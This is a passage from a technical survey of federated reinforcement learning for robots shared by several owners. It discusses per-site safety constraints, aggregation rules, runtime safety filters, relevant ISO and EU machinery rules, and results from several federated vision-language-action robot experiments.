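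A deliberate signal, such as a site label, is safer. The policy could then drive fast for the warehouse and slowly for the hospital, so both owners would get 10 instead of 6. Jin and colleagues give each site a short private vector of numbers as an extra input. Each site trains its vector along with the network, but the server averages only the network. In their experiments this improved training, and a new site could adapt within a few updates by adjusting only its vector.

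For example, if a private number $z$ replaces $x$ in the clearance formula, the distance becomes $0.4+1.1z$. The warehouse uses 0 and the hospital uses 1. A new clinic that wants 1.2 meters needs to find only one number, about 0.73. A site that wants 2 meters would need 1.45, which works for this formula, but a large network might behave unpredictably when given a value so far outside its training range.

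A private vector only works if the shared network has learned to respond to it. If every owner in the federation wants the same clearance, training won't teach the network to connect the vector with clearance, and a newcomer with a different preference would have to retrain more of the policy. Separate labels for each site can also make the policy less general, because the network can learn site-specific behavior that doesn't transfer. The workshop also has only 500 trips for training the network to use its label.

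Privacy depends on who can see each site's label. If the labels are public and every owner receives the policy, the rival logistics company can enter the warehouse's label in a simulator and study how the warehouse's robots behave. Jin and colleagues avoid this by keeping the vectors at the sites. A curious owner could still try many vectors on the shared network and learn that some member's robots stay 1.5 meters from people, though not necessarily which member's.

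Owners could also give the policy a goal instead of a location, such as "keep 1.5 meters from people". A new owner could then state its own preference without revealing its identity or collecting any data. But if each owner records trips at only one clearance, the training data will contain just three values, and the network may learn to use them as site labels. To teach it what the number means, clients would have to practice with several clearances, including ones they don't want, which is much easier in simulation than on a hospital ward. The owners would also have to agree on which goals the input can express, and any goal they left out would still be averaged. Even when a goal is included, the policy only learns to aim for it, which may not be enough for a limit that robots must never break.

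## Can one policy obey every site's constraints?

Suppose the hospital has a firm rule that no robot may drive faster than half a meter per second near patients. It could write the rule into its reward by subtracting 20 points for every fast trip. The warehouse gains 10 points from every fast trip, and slow trips score zero for both. If the server weights owners by data, with 84% for the warehouse and 16% for the hospital, driving fast everywhere scores $0.84\times10-0.16\times20=5.2$, so the shared policy drives fast. To change this, the hospital would need a penalty above 52.5 points, a threshold that depends on the warehouse's rewards and weight, which the hospital doesn't control.

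A constraint has no such exchange rate. The usual way to write one is as a constrained decision problem, in which each site $i$ has a cost function $c_i$ and a budget $d_i$:

$$\max_\theta\ J_r(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c_i}(\theta)\le d_i\ \text{ for every site } i.$$

Here $J_r$ is the expected discounted return, and $J_{c_i}$ is the expected discounted sum of the cost $c_i$. A policy that exceeds any budget is ruled out, however high its return.

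The budget limits only the expected total, though, so a policy can meet it and still collide occasionally. If a collision adds 100 to the total and nothing else adds to it, a budget of 0.2 allows a collision in about one trip out of 500. *Federated Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Critic Regularization* notes that little federated work directly targets such rare, severe outcomes.

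### How averaging breaks a limit

Suppose two sites each limit expected cost to 0.2. The first site's client trains a policy with an expected cost of 0.1 under its own rule and 0.9 under the other site's rule, which it has never seen. The second client's policy has the reverse costs, so each policy meets its own site's limit. If the robots flip a fair coin before each trip to choose a policy, the expected cost is $0.5\times0.1+0.5\times0.9=0.5$ under both rules, which exceeds both limits. A biased coin doesn't help, because meeting the first limit requires using the first policy on at least seven trips in eight, and meeting the second requires using it on at most one in eight.

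If both policies had stayed within both limits, the coin flip would have too, because its expected cost always lies between theirs. The earlier example of passing a person on the left or right shows that averaging parameters doesn't guarantee even this.

A server that checks constraints only on average can also miss a site that exceeds its limit, just as an average score can hide a badly served owner. In *First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization*, Luo, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) observed this with 20 clients that classified breast cancer data. A method that constrained the clients' average loss on one class kept that average within the limit, but the worst client's loss stayed above it.

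### Limits that only one site can see

Jin, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Constraint Heterogeneity*, train one policy to meet limits that no single client knows in full. (Jin's earlier work on sites with different dynamics had no constraints.) Their method relies on Lagrange multipliers. A multiplier is a price on breaking a limit, and the price keeps rising for as long as the limit stays broken. A robot that knew every limit could train on

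$$L_0(\lambda,\theta)=J_r(\theta)+\sum_{i=1}^N\lambda_i\big(d_i-J_{c_i}(\theta)\big),$$

where $\lambda_i\ge0$ is the multiplier for site $i$. No client can compute this sum, because each one sees only its own costs. Jin and colleagues therefore split it into local parts,

$$L_i(\lambda_i,\theta)=\frac1N J_r(\theta)+\lambda_i\big(d_i-J_{c_i}(\theta)\big),$$

which add up to $L_0$. Training then goes like this:

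1. Each client copies the shared policy, runs it, and estimates the return and its own cost.
2. It adjusts its copy to raise $L_i$.
3. It changes $\lambda_i$ in proportion to $J_{c_i}-d_i$, so the price goes up if the cost is over budget and down if it is under. The price can't fall below zero or rise above a fixed ceiling. (The main text prints this step with the sign reversed, but the appendix has it right.)
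4. After one or more such updates, the server averages the policies with equal weights. Each client carries on with its own $\lambda_i$.

In the algorithm as written, clients send their multipliers to the server, but the server never averages them. An equal-weight average doesn't require the multipliers, so a client could keep its own private. In the neural-network version, the network that predicts a site's costs stays at that site.

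A policy with one parameter, a speed $v$, shows what the multiplier does. All three owners have the same reward, $-\tfrac12(v-1.5)^2$, which is highest at 1.5 m/s, but the hospital alone caps the speed, at 0.5 m/s. At the cap, the three clients' shares of the reward have a combined gradient of 1 toward faster driving, and the hospital's multiplier settles at 1 to cancel it. A fixed penalty of 0.3 would have left the speed at 1.2 m/s, above the hospital's cap.

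The hospital's cap holds even with unequal weights, as long as the multiplier can rise high enough. If the server gave the hospital's copy only 15% of the weight, its multiplier would have to reach 2.2. But Jin and colleagues limited the multiplier to 1 in two of their three neural-network tests. With that limit and a 15% weight, the robots in this example would drive at 1.05 m/s, about twice the hospital's cap.

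Those three tests used standard control problems. In CartPole, a cart balances a pole, and each of two clients forbids different stretches of the track. Each time step in a forbidden stretch counts as one violation, and each client's limit is 20. The inverted-pendulum test is similar but has continuous controls. In Acrobot, a two-link arm swings itself upward. One client forbids pushing within a certain range of angles and the other forbids pulling there, so a policy that fully obeys both has to leave the motor off in that range. Each client's limit in this test is 40.

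Clients that trained alone obeyed their own limit but broke the other client's. The federated policy obeyed both limits in all three problems and earned about as much reward as an agent that could see every constraint. This is good evidence that a policy can learn to obey a rule that most of its clients never observe. But in CartPole and the inverted pendulum, every method reached the maximum reward, including clients that ignored the other limit. Obeying the second limit therefore didn't reduce reward in those two problems, whereas obeying the hospital's speed cap probably would.

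The theory also requires conditions that the three robot owners don't meet. All clients must have the same reward and dynamics and differ only in their constraints. Some policy must also meet every limit with room to spare, so that $J_{c_i}+\xi\le d_i$ at every site for some slack $\xi>0$. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the multipliers at the solution can add up to as much as $1/((1-\gamma)\xi)$. With $\gamma=0.9$, that is 100 for a slack of 0.1 and 1,000 for a slack of 0.01.

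The guarantee doesn't cover a hospital that wants its robots never to exceed the cap. That hospital would need a budget of zero, which can't meet the slack condition if costs can't be negative.

More constraints also slow convergence. With $N$ clients and $E$ local updates between averages, the bounds on lost reward and constraint violation contain a term on the order of $EN/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps. Twice as many constraints can therefore require four times as many steps. Jin and colleagues point out that the known bounds for a single agent that sees all the constraints also worsen as constraints are added, so federation isn't the cause.

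A bigger problem for a hospital is that robots training on the ward will exceed the limit while they learn, because a multiplier rises only after the limit has been exceeded. The guarantee also applies only to a policy drawn at random from all the policies produced during training, so the final policy could still exceed the limit.

### Training for the worst site

Luo and colleagues do without multipliers, which can go out of date when clients miss rounds. Write $g_i$ for site $i$'s cost minus its budget, so that a positive value means the site is over. In each round:

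1. The server sends out the shared policy, and each client reports $g_i$ and its loss.
2. The server computes a weighted average of the $g_i$, with weights proportional to $e^{\alpha g_i}$, so the site furthest over its budget counts most.
3. If this average is below a small threshold, all clients train on their objectives, and the server gives most weight to the client with the highest loss. Otherwise all clients spend the round reducing their costs, and the server gives most weight to the worst violation.

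If $\alpha$ is too small, the server can overlook a violation at one site. Suppose the hospital is over its budget by 0.3 and the other two sites are under theirs by 0.2. With $\alpha=1$ the weighted average is only 0.03, so a server with a threshold of 0.05 would treat the limits as met. With $\alpha=10$ the average is 0.29. But a large $\alpha$ makes the weights jump from one client to another. In Luo and colleagues' two-client example, training never settles if $\alpha$ times the step size is above 2. The client furthest over its budget also has to take part in training, and in their experiments lower participation made the limits harder to enforce.

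The method was tested on ten CartPole clients, each with its own safety budget between 25 and 35. Four clients had Earth's gravity, three had Mars's and three had roughly Jupiter's, with different masses and pole lengths. Every time step in a forbidden zone or with the pole more than 6 degrees from upright counted as 1 against a client's budget. The table shows results for the worst client, averaged over five training runs, with standard deviations.

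| Method | Violations | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Constrains the average client | 379.2 ± 24.6 | 61.0 ± 69.5 |
| Constrains the worst client | 306.6 ± 24.6 | 69.7 ± 67.4 |

Violations fell by 19%, while returns differed by far less than the spread between runs. Luo and colleagues conclude that the most vulnerable clients stay "within their safety envelopes", but 306.6 violations remained. They don't define the unit, so it's hard to tell how far over budget the worst client was. Their convergence proof assumes convex losses and constraints, which neural-network policies don't have.

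Another option is to reduce the weight of clients that break limits. The evidence comes from outside robotics. In *Constraint-Aware Aggregation for Federated Reinforcement Learning in Microgrid Energy Coordination*, Haider and Mason (2026) simulated five dairy farms whose batteries draw on one power line of limited capacity. Each farm has an average reward $R_i$ and an estimated share $V_i$ of any overload. The server weights each farm's policy by $R_i-V_i$, shifted so that the lowest-scoring farm gets almost no weight. Mean violations fell from 9.77 with FedAvg to 0.90, and rewards improved. With real demand data from a Finnish farm, violations fell from 12.90 to 2.26.

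This rule would probably backfire for robots with separate limits. The farms share one limit, so a farm with a high $V_i$ helps cause the overload. When each site has its own limit, a client reports violations because the shared policy breaks that client's limit. If the shared policy drives the robots at 1.0 m/s, only the hospital's limit is exceeded, and this rule would reduce the hospital's weight, whereas Luo and colleagues' method would increase it.

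### What it costs to be compatible

Suppose all three owners have speed caps: 0.5 m/s in the hospital, 1.0 in the workshop and 1.5 in the warehouse. Averaging the caps by data share gives 1.325 m/s, which is too fast for the hospital and the workshop. To obey all three caps, a single policy that can't tell the sites apart can't exceed 0.5 m/s anywhere. At that speed, a 60-meter trip in the warehouse takes two minutes instead of 40 seconds.

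No aggregation rule can improve on this, because it is the correct solution to the constrained problem. Adding another owner's constraints cannot improve it and may make it worse. If a fourth site joined with a cap of 0.3 m/s, everyone's robots would slow down again, even if that site supplied only a thousandth of the data. Under shared constraints, the strictest owner sets the speed for everyone, whatever its size, whereas weighted averaging gives small owners too little influence.

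Sometimes no single policy can obey every site's constraints. Suppose one owner's warehouse robots must drive at 1.0 m/s or faster to keep pace with a conveyor belt, while another owner limits its robots to 0.5 m/s. No speed meets both requirements, so no policy satisfies both owners.

Training with multipliers wouldn't reveal this conflict. In the one-parameter example, if both multipliers adjust at the same rate, they both rise without limit and the speed hovers at 0.75 m/s, which breaks both limits. If each multiplier has a ceiling of 1, the hospital's reaches it first, because it also has to counteract a reward that favors speed. The policy then settles at 1.0 m/s, which meets the warehouse's minimum but is twice the hospital's cap.

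For simple limits, the owners can check before training whether one policy can satisfy every site by comparing the highest minimum with the lowest maximum. There is no such quick check for limits on quantities like expected collisions, but Lagrange multipliers that never stop rising are a warning sign that the limits conflict. A policy whose input identifies the site can use a different speed in each building, which removes the conflict between speed limits. Training alone still doesn't guarantee that the policy will keep to those speeds.

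### Enforcing limits at the site

The owners could instead leave the limits out of the shared policy and enforce them on each robot after aggregation. Each owner would install a filter between the policy and the motors to check every action and change any that would break a rule.

For a speed cap, the filter outputs the smaller of the policy's speed and the cap. If the shared policy outputs 1.5 m/s everywhere, the robots drive at 0.5 m/s in the hospital, 1.0 m/s in the workshop and 1.5 m/s in the warehouse. No site's robots have to slow down for another site's cap, and no owner has to tell anyone its limit.

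Some limits require looking ahead. A robot that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 1.1 meters to stop from 1.5 m/s, so a filter that acts only at the edge of a forbidden zone acts too late. To build a shield, the owner uses a model of the site to work out in advance which actions in each situation leave the robot a way to stay safe. If the policy picks an action that doesn't, the shield replaces it with one that does.

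A control barrier function does something similar for continuous motion. The owner chooses a function $h$ that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. The filter then sends the motors the action $a$ closest to the policy's choice $\pi_\theta(o)$ that keeps $h$ from falling too fast:

$$\min_a\ \lVert a-\pi_\theta(o)\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h\ge-\beta h ,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under action $a$, and $\beta>0$ sets how abruptly the robot may approach the limit. For the hospital's clearance of 1.5 meters, $h$ is the distance to the person minus 1.5. If the person stands still and $\beta$ is 1 per second, the robot may approach at 1.5 m/s from three meters away, at 0.5 m/s from two meters, and not at all at 1.5 meters. A policy that asks for 1.0 m/s at two meters gets 0.5, and a policy that asks for 0.3 gets 0.3.

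If $h$ starts positive and the robot always has an allowed action, $h$ never drops below zero. This holds for any policy, even one that averaging has ruined, and at every moment, not just on average over many trips. The server's procedure cannot give the hospital as strong a guarantee.

But this assurance depends on the accuracy of the filter's model. If the person at two meters is walking toward the robot at 1 m/s, the same condition requires the robot to back away at 0.5 m/s, which it can't do with a wall behind it. If the filter wrongly models the person as stationary, the clearance is gone in about 0.4 seconds. A filter also can't react to a hazard that its sensors miss, such as a glass door, or that its model omits, such as a tray sticking out past the robot's base.

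Other rules don't fit into a filter, because a filter needs a quantity to compute and a threshold to compare it with. "Don't startle patients" and "let a nurse in a hurry go first" provide neither, so an owner has to teach them through rewards or demonstrations, and averaging can still weaken what the policy learns.

The filter can also stop the robot from doing its job. Suppose the shared policy has learned from the warehouse to pass people at 40 centimeters, and a patient is standing in a corridor too narrow to leave 1.5 meters. The policy keeps issuing commands to drive past, and the filter keeps blocking them. The robot obeys the hospital's limit but can't make its delivery until the patient leaves. A policy trained for the hospital might have taken another corridor.

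The hospital can reduce such stalls by keeping the filter on during local training. Blocked trips then lower the return, so the hospital's copy of the policy learns to plan around the limit. That copy gets only 15% of the weight when the server averages the policies, so the hospital should probably keep what it learned in a private layer or relearn it by fine-tuning after each download. None of the constrained-training experiments above ran its policy with a filter, so we don't know how often an averaged policy would stall.

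### What the standards and the law require

The first part of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, treats the robot as an incomplete machine (ISO, 2025). The second part covers the finished application, from design and commissioning to disposal (ISO, *Robotics*, 2025). Differences between sites fall under this second part, which emphasizes risk assessment, according to The Robot Report. For applications where people and robots work together, ISO (2025) includes a clause on assessing contact between operators and the robot's moving parts.

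The new edition also allows more variation between sites. According to IBF Solutions, which publishes on machinery safety, the earlier standards required the same level of reliability for all safety-related control functions. The new second part gives a default level for almost every conceivable safety function, and the designer either accepts the default or sets the level through a comprehensive risk assessment. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* points out that an owner that assembles its own robot cell takes on these duties, because they apply to whoever does the integration work, regardless of the kind of company.

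Requirements of this kind suit a fixed speed limiter better than a policy that changes every round, because an owner can assess the limiter once and keep it. ISO 10218 probably doesn't cover the hospital's robot, though, because both parts of the standard exclude healthcare uses. Part 1 also excludes service robots in places open to the public.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). IBF Solutions reports that industry representatives had asked for some of its requirements to start later, but an August 2026 Northern Ireland Assembly paper still gives the January date. Machines that manufacturers place on the market under the old directive before that date can stay on sale, according to IBF Solutions.

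Under the regulation, a control system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and the manufacturer's risk assessment has to cover the ways the system's behavior can foreseeably evolve. A robot that downloads a new policy after every federated round seems clearly covered by these rules. It's less clear whether they cover a policy that stops changing before the robot goes on sale. According to Cristal Standards (2025), a compliance blog, they apply to any learned behavior, whenever the learning took place, but that is only one reading.

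The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that safety components with self-evolving behavior based on machine learning need enhanced conformity assessment, and that those who modify machinery will have to assess the risk. An owner that installs a new shared policy every month may fall under the rule on modification, depending on whether the manufacturer planned for such updates.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, clarifies that an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is intended only for automation or better performance. A policy that moves boxes while a separate limiter caps the robot's speed would therefore probably not count, while a policy that the hospital relies on to keep robots away from patients would. This gives manufacturers a legal as well as a technical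 reason to keep hard limits out of the learned policy. It's less obvious who the provider is when several owners have trained the policy together.

The same amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, moves the detailed AI requirements for machinery out of the AI Act and into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must set them out in further legal acts that apply by 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires these acts to reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on risk management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the same date for high-risk AI built into other products. From January 2027 until the Commission's acts apply, robot makers will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements, including its rules on self-evolving behavior, but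 not the detailed AI requirements.

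## Which owners' skills survive in robot experiments?

A speed limiter can keep a shared policy slow on a hospital ward, but if averaging erases the policy's ability to hold the workshop's parts, the workshop has to train that skill back in. Several experiments, most of them in simulation, give some idea of when averaging erases a skill.

### Eight clients in simulation

Duan and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained vision-language-action models with DECENT-VLA, their open-source testbed. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 and $\pi_{0.5}$ each have more than three billion parameters, and SmolVLA has 450 million. Each of eight clients had five of the 40 LIBERO tasks, with no overlap, and a little over 200 demonstrations. The table gives success rates over ten trials per task for centralized training and for FedAvg.

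| Suite | $\pi_{0.5}$ | GR00T | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97% → 92% | 97% → 91% | 89% → 75% |
| Object | 99% → 100% | 97% → 99% | 97% → 70% |
| Goal | 97% → 99% | 99% → 95% | 95% → 81% |
| Long | 95% → 99% | 94% → 79% | 79% → 75% |
| All 40 tasks | 97.0% → 97.5% | 96.75% → 91.0% | 90.0% → 75.25% |

The half-point gain for $\pi_{0.5}$ is a difference of two trials in 400. It may also be slightly overstated, because each federated figure is the run's best score over all the rounds tested. Still, eight clients that never shared demonstrations produced a policy about as good as one trained on all of them.

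Duan and colleagues attribute the differences between models to pretraining. $\pi_{0.5}$ was pretrained on over 10,000 hours of robot data and SmolVLA on roughly 100, so the weights of SmolVLA's clients had to move much further from their common starting point to learn their tasks. This fits the theory of why averaging works near a shared start. But SmolVLA is also about a seventh the size of the other models, and three models are too few to tell whether pretraining or size explains the differences.

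The scores are averages over all 40 tasks, so they only give a lower bound on each client's success rate. Each client's tasks account for 50 of the 400 trials. The federated $\pi_{0.5}$ failed ten trials, so even if all ten were on one client's tasks, that client's success rate would be 80%. GR00T averaged 91%, so one client's success rate could have been as low as about 30%. SmolVLA failed 99 trials, so one client could have failed every trial on all five of its tasks.

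The choice of aggregation rule made little difference. On $\pi_{0.5}$, the only model in this comparison, FedAvg scored 97.5%, FedAdam (which uses an adaptive optimizer at the server) 96.25%, and FedProx 94.25%. FedAvg succeeded in only five more trials than FedAdam. FedProx probably did worse because its penalty kept clients' weights too close to the shared model on tasks that required larger changes.

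Duan and colleagues also tested the policies after swapping the positions of objects. The federated $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded 43.25% of the time, compared with 22.5% for the centralized one. They suggest that the centralized policy had memorized where objects stood during training. Each client could memorize only the layouts of its own five tasks, and averaging then weakened whatever the other seven clients hadn't also learned. That helped here, but averaging could also weaken something that only the workshop's policy has learned.

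When the goal of a task was changed, no policy succeeded more than 5% of the time, regardless of how it was trained. Owners who hope to state their preferences in the policy's input may therefore find that the policy does not follow them.

### Averaging only part of the network

The same testbed let clients keep some layers private, either the action head or the backbone, which handles images and language. In the runs with private layers, each client used its own policy on its own five tasks. Together, the clients' tasks are the same 40, so the averages are comparable.

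| What the server averages | $\pi_{0.5}$ | GR00T | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything that clients train | 97.5% | 91.0% | 75.25% |
| Action head only | 95.25% | 86.25% | 81.5% |
| Backbone only | 97.25% | 71.25% | 85.75% |

SmolVLA gained 10.5 points when its clients kept their own action heads, recovering most of what it had lost to averaging. The larger models gained nothing. The GR00T runs are not quite comparable, because the model's backbone stayed frozen in the fully shared run but not in the other two.

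GR00T's drop from 91.0% to 86.25% also shows how an average can hide a large loss for one client. Duan and colleagues report that two tasks of a single client account for most of it. The drop amounts to 19 more failed trials, and the two tasks have only 20 trials between them. If the whole drop fell on those tasks, that client's score fell by 38 points, compared with 4.75 for the average.

Private layers also leave nothing ready for a new owner. The server's model, without any client's private part, scored zero in every configuration tested.

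### The same policy on physical arms

In simulation, the clients differed only in their tasks. Duan and colleagues then moved $\pi_{0.5}$ to popular, low-cost SO-101 arms at two and then three physical sites. Each of the six tasks was to put a cube of one color on a cube of another. Each task had 50 demonstrations, slightly more than the average LIBERO task, all from the site that owned it. Operators tested each policy ten times on each of the six tasks at every site.

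| Sites | Trials | Centralized | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, three tasks each | 120 | 70.8% | 55.0% |
| Three, two tasks each | 180 | 67.8% | 43.3% |

These gaps are too large to put down to luck, and they appeared with the model that had lost nothing in simulation. (The two experiments trained separate models on different divisions of the tasks, so the table doesn't show that adding a third site made things worse.)

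The likely cause is the difference in calibration between the arms, which put the recorded wrist angles at two of the sites on opposite sides of zero. Suppose the same grip requires a reading of 50 degrees at one site and −50 at the other. If averaging the parameters works roughly like averaging the actions, the shared policy outputs a wrist angle near zero, which is wrong on both arms.

The failures fit this explanation. The federated policy typically reached the correct cube but couldn't grasp it stably or stack it precisely. An instruction referred to the same cube at every site, so the policy retained that knowledge, but the joint angles needed to pick the cube up differed between sites, which made the policy less precise.

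A single policy can at least partly handle both calibrations because it receives the joint positions and camera images and can learn which arm it is controlling. The centralized policy did considerably better with the same demonstrations, so most of the problem comes from averaging rather than from using one policy. Owners could perhaps avoid it by calibrating their arms the same way before training. But the study didn't test matched arms, and the sites also differed in lighting, background and camera placement.

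Stacking itself may be part of the problem too. FedAvg's policy also did badly at stacking in the Co-VLA test on a physical arm, though it did well on tasks that needed less precision. Averaging may make precise movements less accurate even when calibration isn't an issue.

Duan and colleagues checked the result from the three sites in a simulated copy of one site's setup, using 258 cube positions taken from the demonstrations.

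| Furthest stage reached | Centralized | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|
| Carried the cube over the target, or better | 47.3% | 37.2% |
| Completed the stack | 13.6% | 7.8% |

Both policies did far worse here than on the real arms, so the copy isn't a good guide to absolute success rates. It does support the ranking, which stayed the same when the researchers moved the cubes by up to five centimeters. The federated policy's advantage with swapped objects in LIBERO did not appear here.

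### When no other client practices the task

Owners with unusual work have the most reason to worry about averaging. *ForgeVLA* tests this concern, although its main purpose was to use recordings that have no written instructions. Each client uses a classifier to pick the most plausible instruction for each recording from a fixed list, then trains on the completed data. In the main experiments, ten clients each held three of a suite's ten tasks, so an average of three clients trained on each task.

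| Suite | Centralized | FedAvg | ForgeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 98.8% | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| Spatial | 85.8% | 68.6% | 72.6% |
| Long | 79.0% | 52.8% | 63.6% |
| Goal | 75.8% | 28.8% | 55.2% |

FedAvg lost almost nothing on the Object suite but 47 points on the Goal suite. The Goal suite varies what the robot should do, so the policy has to rely on the instruction more than on the scene. The researchers found that federated training had pushed the network's internal representations of different tasks close together, which they call feature collapse. This makes it hard for the network to distinguish one client's task from another's.

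This looks like evidence that differing goals are harder to average than differing objects, but in Duan's results, SmolVLA lost more on Object than on Goal, and $\pi_{0.5}$ lost nothing on either.

In another set of runs on the Goal suite, the researchers changed the number of tasks per client.

| Tasks per client | FedAvg | ForgeVLA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4.2% | 28.7% |
| 3 | 17.6% | 41.6% |
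| 5 | 75.6% | 85.6% |
| 10 | 93.2% | 95.4% |

When each client had only one task, no client reinforced another's skill, and almost no skills survived. ForgeVLA's corrections didn't help. The model's size didn't prevent the loss either. At 3.9 billion parameters, it is larger than $\pi_{0.5}$, which kept its skills even though its clients had no tasks in common.

Overlap may not explain the whole trend, because clients with more tasks also had richer local data. When each client had ten tasks, FedAvg scored well above the 75.8% that centralized training reached in the main experiments, so that baseline is not an upper limit.

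ForgeVLA adds two things to FedAvg. During local training, an extra loss term keeps the representations of different tasks apart. At the server, a new rule tries to preserve each client's update. If $g_k$ is client $k$'s update and $w_k$ its weight, the server chooses the combined update $\Delta$ that minimizes

$$\sum_k w_k\left(\frac{\Delta\cdot g_k}{\lVert g_k\rVert^2}-1\right)^2+\alpha\,\Big\lVert\Delta-\sum_kw_kg_k\Big\rVert^2 .$$

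The fraction is the share of client $k$'s update that $\Delta$ retains, measured along that update's direction. The fairness example has two equally weighted updates, $(1,0)$ and $(-0.6,0.8)$. Their plain average is $(0.2,0.4)$, which retains 20% of each. With $\alpha=0.1$, the value used in the experiments, the new rule gives about $(0.73,1.47)$, which retains 73% of each. The second term stops the combined update from growing without limit when the clients' updates point in nearly opposite directions.

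On the Goal suite, the extra loss alone raised success from 28.8% to 36.2%, the server rule alone raised it to 49.0%, and the two together raised it to 55.2%. This is some of the better robot evidence for letting every client influence each update. But part of the gain could come from larger steps, since the update in the example is 3.7 times as long as the average.

FedProx did badly here too. As its penalty grew, success fell from 28.0% to 11.2%, 8.4% and 4.2%. The researchers conclude that client drift isn't the cause of the collapse, and add that the collapse occurs even with a single local step. But their implementation counts each full pass over the data as one local step, and even one pass can move a client's model some distance from the shared one, so drift may still contribute.

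They also ran the trained policy on an SO-101 arm, where it completed the tasks they tried. They describe this as a proof of concept and give no success rates.

### Same task, different scenes

Bou Betran and colleagues kept the task fixed and varied the scene. Their benchmark, FLAME, has 400 training environments for each of four tasks, and each environment belongs to one client, which has 100 demonstrations. The environments differ in colors, textures, lighting and camera position, and for three of the tasks also in object size. The researchers tested the shared policy in ten new environments.

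| Task | FedAvg's prediction error | FedAvg's success | Best rule's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a box | 0.062 | 84% | 86% |
| Slide a block | 0.026 | 24% | 28% |
| Scoop with a spatula | 0.039 | 0% | 0% |
| Put a piece on a square peg | 0.310 | 0% | 0% |

None of the four aggregation rules produced a policy that ever succeeded at the last two tasks, which require precise handling of small objects. The policy was a small network that saw images of 64 by 64 pixels, so it might have failed at scooping however it was trained. The study has no centralized or locally trained policy for comparison, so it doesn't show whether averaging destroyed the skill.

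Krum had the best result on the box task. To guard against malicious clients, this rule selects one client's update and discards the rest, so it does no averaging. For this easy task, a single client's model was as useful as a mixture of 20.

FedAvg's predictions were closer to the expert's actions in scooping than in closing the box, yet it never scooped anything. Small mistakes can add up over a movement or ruin a task at the critical moment. Low error on an owner's recordings, which Co-VLA achieved for its smallest contributors, is therefore weak evidence that the owner's robot will work.

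FLAME tested the policy only in new environments, so the results also don't show how well it served the owners who trained it. Each of the 30 rounds used 20 of the 400 clients, chosen at random, so about a fifth of the clients probably never took part.

### Recordings of unequal quality

Owners can share a goal and still have recordings of very different quality. *Federated Ensemble-Directed Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Rengarajan, Ragothaman and colleagues, 2024) studies this case with offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from stored recordings and their rewards without trying new actions. Its method, FEDORA, assumes that all owners have the same dynamics and reward function.

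The experiment began with ten clients and a simulated hopping robot. Five clients had recordings from an expert policy, and five had recordings from a policy that performed about a third as well. Federated averaging produced a worse policy than the ones clients trained alone, so by the participation test these clients should have refused to join. Pooling all the recordings also gave poor results, because this kind of learning works badly on mixed data.

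FEDORA gives more weight to clients that expect their own policies to do well:

$$p_k=\frac{n_k\,e^{\beta J_k}}{\sum_j n_j\,e^{\beta J_j}},$$

where $J_k$ is client $k$'s own estimate of the return from its trained policy, and $\beta$ was 0.1 in the experiments. Between two clients with equal data, an estimate that is 20 points higher brings about 7.4 times the weight. The server averages the clients' critics in the same way.

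Each client also compares the shared policy with its own updated one. Whenever the shared policy looks at least as good, the client reduces the influence of its own recordings by half a percent. After about 140 such reductions, the recordings count half as much as they did at first.

In tests with 50 clients and three simulated robots, FEDORA outperformed the other federated methods and matched or beat training on pooled data. Clients with weaker recordings had their weights in the average fall to zero. Their owners still received a better policy, so leaving these clients out of the average is sensible when everyone wants the same thing.

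The same mechanism could be harmful when owners want different things. Suppose the hospital's robots drive slowly for the patients' sake, but the shared reward counts only speed. The hospital's recordings would look like those of a poor driver, so the hospital would lose its influence on the average, and its own client would gradually stop learning from its careful trips. Rengarajan and colleagues leave clients with different rewards to future work.

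FEDORA was also tested on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, which had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. Each of 20 clients held 300 recorded data points from one of four driving policies. One of these policies ran into obstacles, two avoided them only in some positions, and one drove without collisions. After 100 rounds, FEDORA's policy was the only one to get around the obstacle and reach the target. Federated averaging failed, and so did a version that kept part of each policy private. The results are example paths, not success rates over many trials, and they don't include a client trained alone.

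### Joining compared with training alone

*F-DRL* (Upadhyay, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for individual owners. Seven clients each had one simulated task from Meta-World. The tasks included opening a drawer, closing a drawer, opening a window and closing a window. The clients shared only an encoder, which condenses the robot's state into 16 numbers. Each client then froze the encoder and trained its own policy on its own reward.

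The server gives more weight to clients whose encoders represent movement similarly. The table compares this weighting with FedAvg and with clients that trained alone, on two tasks. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the success rate across three training runs, averaged over the main part of training.

| Task and measure | Alone | FedAvg | F-DRL | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer, final success | 79.4% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 100% |
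| Open drawer, spread | 18.9 | 20.1 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| Open window, final success | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Open window, spread | 4.0 | 19.1 | 6.5 | 10.1 |

The owner of the drawer task gained about 20 points by joining. The owner of the window task gained nothing, and its training was steadiest when it worked alone. Averaging their results would make it look as if both had a reason to join.

The comparison is flawed because the clients that trained alone learned the encoder and the policy together instead of one after the other. Some of the drawer owner's gain could come from that difference. The similarity weights also stayed between roughly 0.13 and 0.16, close to the equal weight of 0.143. Such small adjustments probably don't explain all of the improvement in stability over FedAvg, especially with only three runs.

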